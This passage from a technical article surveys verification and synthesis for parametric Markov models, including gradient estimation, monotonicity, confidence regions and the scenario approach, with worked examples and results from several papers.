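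The best variant always beat particle swarms and was often at least ten times as fast as the convex method from 2018, though it lost on a model in which a robot samples rocks. Heck and colleagues didn't compare it with the newer series of linear programs. The variant found a solution for a maze with 5,340 states and 2,624 parameters, but every gradient method timed out on a version with 61,000 states and 29,749 parameters.

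### Estimating the gradient from simulations

Solving a linear system for every parameter becomes slow on large models. *Log-Derivative Trick for Parametric Markov Chains* (Gall, Hasuo and Seiller, October 2026) presents a method that estimates the gradient from simulated runs. At each step of a run, the method divides the derivative of the transition's probability by that probability. It adds these numbers over the run and multiplies the sum by the reward at the end, here 1 for reaching the target and 0 for the dead end.

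In the example, a successful run contributes 1/x − 1/(1−x) + 1/x, which is 2 at x = 0.5. One run in eight succeeds on average, so the expected contribution per run is 2/8 = 0.25, the exact gradient. The estimate is unbiased but noisy. With ten runs, there is a 26% chance that none succeeds, which would make the estimate zero.

The amount of computation in the new method depends on the length of the runs rather than on the number of states. On synthetic models with about 260,000 states and 100 parameters, an exact solver took more than 200 seconds to compute one gradient. The new method was much faster, and with a million runs its estimate differed from the exact gradient by about 1.3%.

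Gall and colleagues also ran complete 100-second searches on 100 models, each with 5,000 states and 100 parameters. The exact solvers completed very few steps and improved the reward only slightly. Estimates from 10 or 100 runs gave the fastest initial progress, but larger samples came closer to the best reward.

All the discrete models came from Gall and colleagues' own generator, so the results don't show how the method would perform on the POMDP benchmarks. The measured times also exclude the exact calculation of the reward after each step. A search that uses these estimates still needs at least one ordinary model check at the end to prove that its answer meets the specification.

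### When monotonicity helps

Search becomes much easier if the probability is monotonic in a parameter, meaning that it only rises or only falls as the parameter grows. The best value of that parameter is then at one end of its range. If the probability is monotonic in every parameter, a single corner of the region gives the optimum, and one model check there settles feasibility. Monotonicity also helps with region verification, because one can fix each monotonic parameter at its worst value, which leaves parameter lifting with fewer ranges to split.

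Disproving monotonicity takes only three points. In the example, the probability is 0.125 at x = 0.5, about 0.148 at x = 2/3 and 0.081 at x = 0.9, so it first rises and then falls. Proving monotonicity is much harder, and Spel, Junges and Katoen (2019) showed in *Are Parametric Markov Chains Monotonic?* that it is at least as hard as region verification, the problem that monotonicity is meant to simplify.

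They therefore developed a test that takes little computation and can prove monotonicity in some cases. Otherwise, it returns "unknown". The test uses the chain's graph to rank states by their probability of reaching the target, without calculating the probabilities. It then checks whether a larger x always shifts probability towards the higher-ranked successor. For example, a chain might reach the target with probability x on its first try and, if that fails, get a second try with the same probability. A larger x makes the better outcome more likely in both states, so the chain is monotonic.

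In the three-state example, a larger x helps in the first and third states but hurts in the second, so the test is inconclusive. The test is still inconclusive if x can't exceed 0.6, even though the probability rises throughout that range.

In their experiments, the test detected monotonicity in several benchmarks, and using it made parameter synthesis up to ten times faster. Jansen and colleagues caution that the test doesn't always save more time than it takes. They describe a later method that alternates the test with parameter lifting. The bounds from lifting help to rank the states, and any monotonicity found reduces the splitting. This method can find the optimum to within a chosen accuracy and prove that it has done so. Gradient descent benefits from monotonicity without having to establish it, because the gradient of a monotonic function keeps pointing towards the same corner.

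Before testing for monotonicity, Engelen, Pérez and Rao (2025), in *Analyzing Value Functions of States in Parametric Markov Chains*, merge states that have the same probability of reaching the target for all parameter values. This shrank some existing benchmarks and sped up both the monotonicity test and parameter lifting.

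## What do these methods offer when the probabilities are learned from data?

Engineers often estimate a model's probabilities from measurements, so they know them only approximately. Region verification can still give a guarantee. The data yield a confidence region, a set of parameter values that contains the true ones with a chosen confidence. If every value in this region satisfies the specification, the real system satisfies it with at least the same confidence. This guarantee holds only if the parametric model has the right form and the observations are independent.

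### From observations to a guarantee

The chain that illustrated parameter lifting moves from s0 to s1 with probability x, and between s1 and s2, in either direction, with probability y. Suppose an engineer samples 20 moves from s0, of which 9 lead to s1, and 100 moves from s1 and s2, of which 55 go from one of these states to the other. The estimates are then x = 0.45 and y = 0.55.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the error of such an estimate. With n independent observations and confidence 1−δ, the error is at most

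√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

To be 95% confident about both parameters at once, the engineer can allow each a 2.5% chance of error. The error limits are then 0.331 for x and 0.148 for y, which gives a box where x is between 0.119 and 0.781 and y is between 0.402 and 0.698. This box lies inside the larger one where lifting proved, after one split, that the chain reaches the target with probability at most 0.72. The engineer can therefore be 95% confident that the real system meets that requirement. Here, 95% confidence means that at most one data set in twenty leads to a region that misses the true values.

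### Why shared parameters help

The proof relies on the engineer knowing that s1 and s2 share the parameter y. Suppose 60 of the 100 moves started in s1 and 40 in s2, with the same frequency of 0.55 in both. An engineer who treated the two probabilities as unrelated would get a wider interval for each, and the best provable bound would rise to 0.863, which is too high to prove the requirement.

The benefit grows with the number of transitions that share a parameter. At 95% confidence, 100 observations of one transition give an error of about 0.136. If ten transitions are known to have the same probability, pooling their 1,000 observations reduces the error to 0.043. Without pooling, each of the ten intervals needs 99.5% confidence to ensure that all are correct with 95% confidence, which increases the error to 0.173.

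Pooling requires identical expressions. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) also uses relations between different expressions. In its example, a Mars rover communicates over two unreliable satellite channels. At each position, the probability of success is a weighted sum of the two channels' reliabilities, with known weights. Suppose the data show that the first channel's reliability is between 0.7 and 0.8, and that the average of the two is between 0.6 and 0.7. The second channel's reliability must then be between 0.4 and 0.7, even if nobody has observed that channel alone.

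A wrong pooled estimate can do more damage than a wrong separate one. In *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) use recorded runs of an existing policy to look for a new one that, with high confidence, is at most a set amount worse. An established algorithm departs from the old policy only where an action has been observed in a state some minimum number of times, for instance 200. Their version also counts observations from other states where the action has the same parametric probabilities, so it reaches the minimum sooner.

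Each experiment ran with 1,024 random seeds. In a grid world and a biased game of rock-paper-scissors, pooling cut the data needed by a factor of more than 100. In three of the five environments, however, some of the worst runs performed worse than the old policy, and the shortfall was larger with pooling because one bad estimate affected many states. In rock-paper-scissors, raising the minimum number of observations from 200 to 1,000 suppressed this effect, and pooling still needed less data. All the losses stayed within the permitted amount.

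### Sampling whole models

A confidence region suits a parameter with a fixed but unknown value, such as a component's failure rate. Other parameters vary, such as the wind on the day of a flight. *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs*, by Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues, including Katoen (2022), treats such parameters as random. The method works without knowledge of their distribution, but it requires independent samples from it, for instance from weather records. The goal is to determine how likely a random draw is to produce a model that satisfies the specification.

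Their method, the scenario approach, draws many parameter values and runs an ordinary model checker on each resulting model. Suppose 1,000 draws all satisfy the specification. If the probability that a draw satisfies it were below 0.995, the chance of 1,000 successes in a row would be below 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. This gives 99% confidence that a new draw satisfies the specification with probability at least 0.995.

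In general, N successes give a lower bound of (1−β)^(1/N) with confidence β. Badings and colleagues prove that this bound holds even if one sets the specification's threshold after sampling, at the worst value found. A second theorem covers thresholds fixed in advance and allows violations. If k of the N samples violate the specification, the lower bound is the number t that solves

(1−β)/N = Σ C(N, i) · (1−t)^i · t^(N−i), summed from i = 0 to k.

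The right-hand side is the probability of at most k violations when each sample succeeds with probability t. Dividing by N on the left accounts for k being unknown before sampling and makes the result cautious. For 1,000 samples without a violation, the theorem gives 0.989 instead of 0.995. With 20 violations in 100 samples, it gives 0.622 at 99% confidence. The theorem replaces an incorrect one in the 2020 conference version.

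The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the number of states or parameters, although a larger model takes longer to check. Greater confidence requires relatively few extra samples. By the first formula, a bound of 0.995 needs 919 samples at 99% confidence and 1,838 at 99.99%. Raising the bound to 0.9995 takes 9,209 samples even at 99% confidence.

In the main experiment, a drone carries a payload through a valley with obstacles. The model has about 10,000 states and 900 parameters that describe the effects of the weather. The specification requires that some policy reach the target safely with probability at least 0.9. Sampling and checking 5,000 models took 9.5 minutes. With all weather conditions equally likely, the drone meets the specification on at least 90.6% of days and fails it on at least 5.4%, each with 99.99% confidence. When the wind is twice as likely to push the drone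 north, the lower bound for meeting the specification falls to 77.0%.

Badings and colleagues also compared their results with those of parameter lifting on older benchmarks. For a NAND circuit with 35,112 states, lifting had proved that 73.3% of the parameter space violates the specification. With 25,000 samples, the scenario approach could confirm this figure with only 97.5% confidence, and a slightly lower figure, 73.27%, with 99.99% confidence. Lifting also shows where the violating values are, while the scenario approach only estimates what share of the parameter space they make up.

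Unlike a guarantee for every value, a bound of 0.995 allows up to one draw in 200 to violate the specification, perhaps badly. Badings and colleagues consider this an advantage when a guarantee for every value would be too strict. For example, a drone that flies well in most weather would fail a test that included every rare storm. The bound applies only if future conditions follow the distribution the samples came from.

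In the University of Twente's *making uncertain software predictable*, Katoen criticises simulation as a way of checking probabilistic software, because one doesn't know when to stop simulating and because simulations can't guarantee correct operation under extreme conditions. The scenario approach deals with the first objection, since the desired bound determines the number of samples, but its guarantee doesn't cover rare extreme conditions.

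Other researchers use the same kind of sampling to approximate the whole solution function. Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models*, check the model at random parameter values and fit a polynomial that makes the largest error at these points as small as possible. One of their examples is a cloud service that admits a request with probability p and can then repair a fault, with success probability q, or migrate the request. From 280 samples they approximate the best probability of recovery by

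−0.323 + 0.912p + 0.352q.

With 95% confidence, this formula is within 0.082 of the true value on at least 95% of the parameter space. The number of samples required grows with the number of coefficients, and so with the number of parameters, unlike in the method of Badings and colleagues.

Chi and colleagues also searched for the best parameter values with DIRECT, an algorithm that repeatedly divides the parameter space into smaller boxes. On 2,997 benchmarks, DIRECT solved fewer cases than their sampling-based optimiser. When both succeeded, DIRECT was usually faster and often found slightly better values.

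### Choosing a policy before or after the parameters are known

In a parametric MDP, a guarantee also depends on what the policy's designer knows. Suppose a drone can fly round a hill on either side. It arrives safely with probability x on the left and 1−x on the right, where x depends on the day's wind and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The specification requires the probability of arriving safely to be at least 0.6. A pilot who knows x takes the better side and meets the specification on 80% of days, failing only when x is between 0.4 and 0.6. A pilot who must choose one side for all days meets it on only 40%, and choosing the side at random doesn't help.

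Badings and colleagues assume, as do Chi and colleagues, that the policy is chosen after the parameters are known, so each sampled model can have a different policy. This is reasonable when the parameters can be measured first, like the weather before take-off. When the parameters are learned from data, however, their true values usually remain unknown, and a single policy has to work for the whole confidence region. If the specification must hold under every policy, as when a hostile environment makes the choices, it does not matter whether the policy is chosen before or after the parameters are known.

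Finding the best single policy is NP-hard in general, because the worst parameter value must be the same in every state. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore enlarge the set of models in one of three ways, all of which preserve the confidence guarantee. The tightest gives each state and action its own copy of the parameters, as parameter lifting does, but takes the values from the confidence region instead of a box. The second takes less computation. It finds the lowest and highest value of each expression over the region and treats the transitions as independent intervals. The third draws a box around the region and derives the intervals from the box.

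They tested these methods on six families of models, using 100,000 simulated runs and 99.9% confidence. For the policy that is optimal in the true model, they computed the lowest and highest values consistent with the data. The table compares intervals based on pooling alone with intervals computed for each expression from the region. The first two rows show probabilities, and the last shows an expected reward.

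| Model | States | Pooling alone | Using the region |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft | 294,458 | 0.628 to 0.920 | 0.754 to 0.850 |
| Mars rover | 1,749,083 | 0 to 0.877 | 0.599 to 0.635 |
| Betting game | 93,825 | 17.5 to 263 | 56.5 to 65.5 |

For the rover, the better bounds took 2,306 seconds instead of 2,169, but the tightest method exceeded the two-hour limit on every version of the model. Computing intervals for each expression also timed out on another betting model, which had 185,209 different expressions. On that model, the simple box took 11 minutes and narrowed the range from 13–110 to 25.4–31.7. On a third model, the box gave a range of 16.6–5,422, far wider than the 38.4–49.3 from pooling alone.

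When the program alternated between collecting data and improving its policy, using the region reduced the number of runs needed for a given guarantee by up to a factor of ten.

### Probabilities predicted by machine learning

Sometimes a machine-learning model predicts a chain's probabilities from features such as a patient's age. In *Formal Verification of Markov Processes with Learned Parameters*, Maaz and Chan (2025) find the best and worst result over all inputs in a given set, for example all patients over 60. They encode the trained model and the chain's equations as one optimisation problem. Before solving it, they compute bounds on all the unknowns, which makes the solver much faster. With decision trees of depth 8, the average time fell from 665 seconds to 1.7 seconds.

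Neural networks are harder for the solver, which timed out on every instance without the bounds, even with a single hidden layer of five neurons. With the bounds, it solved every instance with one hidden layer and most with two, but it often timed out when both layers had 20 neurons.

Maaz and Chan applied the method to survivors of cardiac arrest, using a decision tree trained on data from 22,017 cases in Canada. The tree predicts a patient's condition on leaving hospital, and a 20-state chain then models the following years. The best possible net monetary benefit, a measure that combines health gains and costs, was about 50% higher for men than for women. This result covers every combination of features in the set, but it assumes the tree's predictions are correct. A confidence region would also have to account for their error.

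### Katoen on AI under uncertainty

In an interview with Barbara Steffen, *Let's Talk AI with Joost-Pieter Katoen* (Katoen and Steffen, 2025), Katoen explains why he thinks this work matters for AI. The interview took place at the AISoLA conference, probably the first one, in Crete in October 2023. Katoen says he is "not an AI expert" but wants AI systems to be dependable when they act under uncertainty, particularly in robots, cars and satellites. He believes formal verification can help to analyse them.

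His example problem is whether one can construct a planner that gets a robot out of a labyrinth in as few steps as possible without hitting other robots. The abstract for a talk on the same subject, RWTH Aachen's *UnRAVeL Survey Lecture*, lists noisy data, limited visibility and unknown environments as sources of uncertainty and recommends automated verification and synthesis based on models.

In the interview, Katoen also calls for regulation to protect human safety and wants both politicians and computer scientists involved. He says trust requires fairness as well as correctness, and cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which tax authorities used software that discriminated against ethnic minorities.

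### What if the model is wrong?

We learn little about the labyrinth robot from a proof about its model if the model is wrong. More data reduce the error in the parameter estimates but can't correct a false assumption about how the probabilities are related.

Data can sometimes reveal such an assumption. In the rover example, the measurements implied a reliability between 0.4 and 0.7 for the second channel. If direct observations put it between 0.75 and 0.85, no pair of reliabilities fits all the data, so the confidence region is empty. Schnitzer and colleagues show that, at 99.9% confidence, a correct model leads to an empty region for at most one data set in 1,000. They therefore treat an empty region as statistical evidence against the model. Learning a separate interval for each transition would not reveal the conflict.

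However, the test can miss errors. With little data, the intervals may be wide enough to overlap even though the model is wrong. Pooling can also hide an error, because it happens before the test. Suppose a model uses the same parameter in two states, but 1,000 observations in each give frequencies of 0.4 and 0.6. The pooled estimate is 0.5, with an error of 0.03 at 95% confidence. This interval excludes both frequencies, yet the region need not be empty. Comparing the two states before pooling would reveal the error.

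When the region is empty, Schnitzer and colleagues suggest going back to separate intervals, which give looser bounds but don't depend on the assumed relations between expressions. These intervals still require that the model has the right states and that each move depends only on the current state and action.
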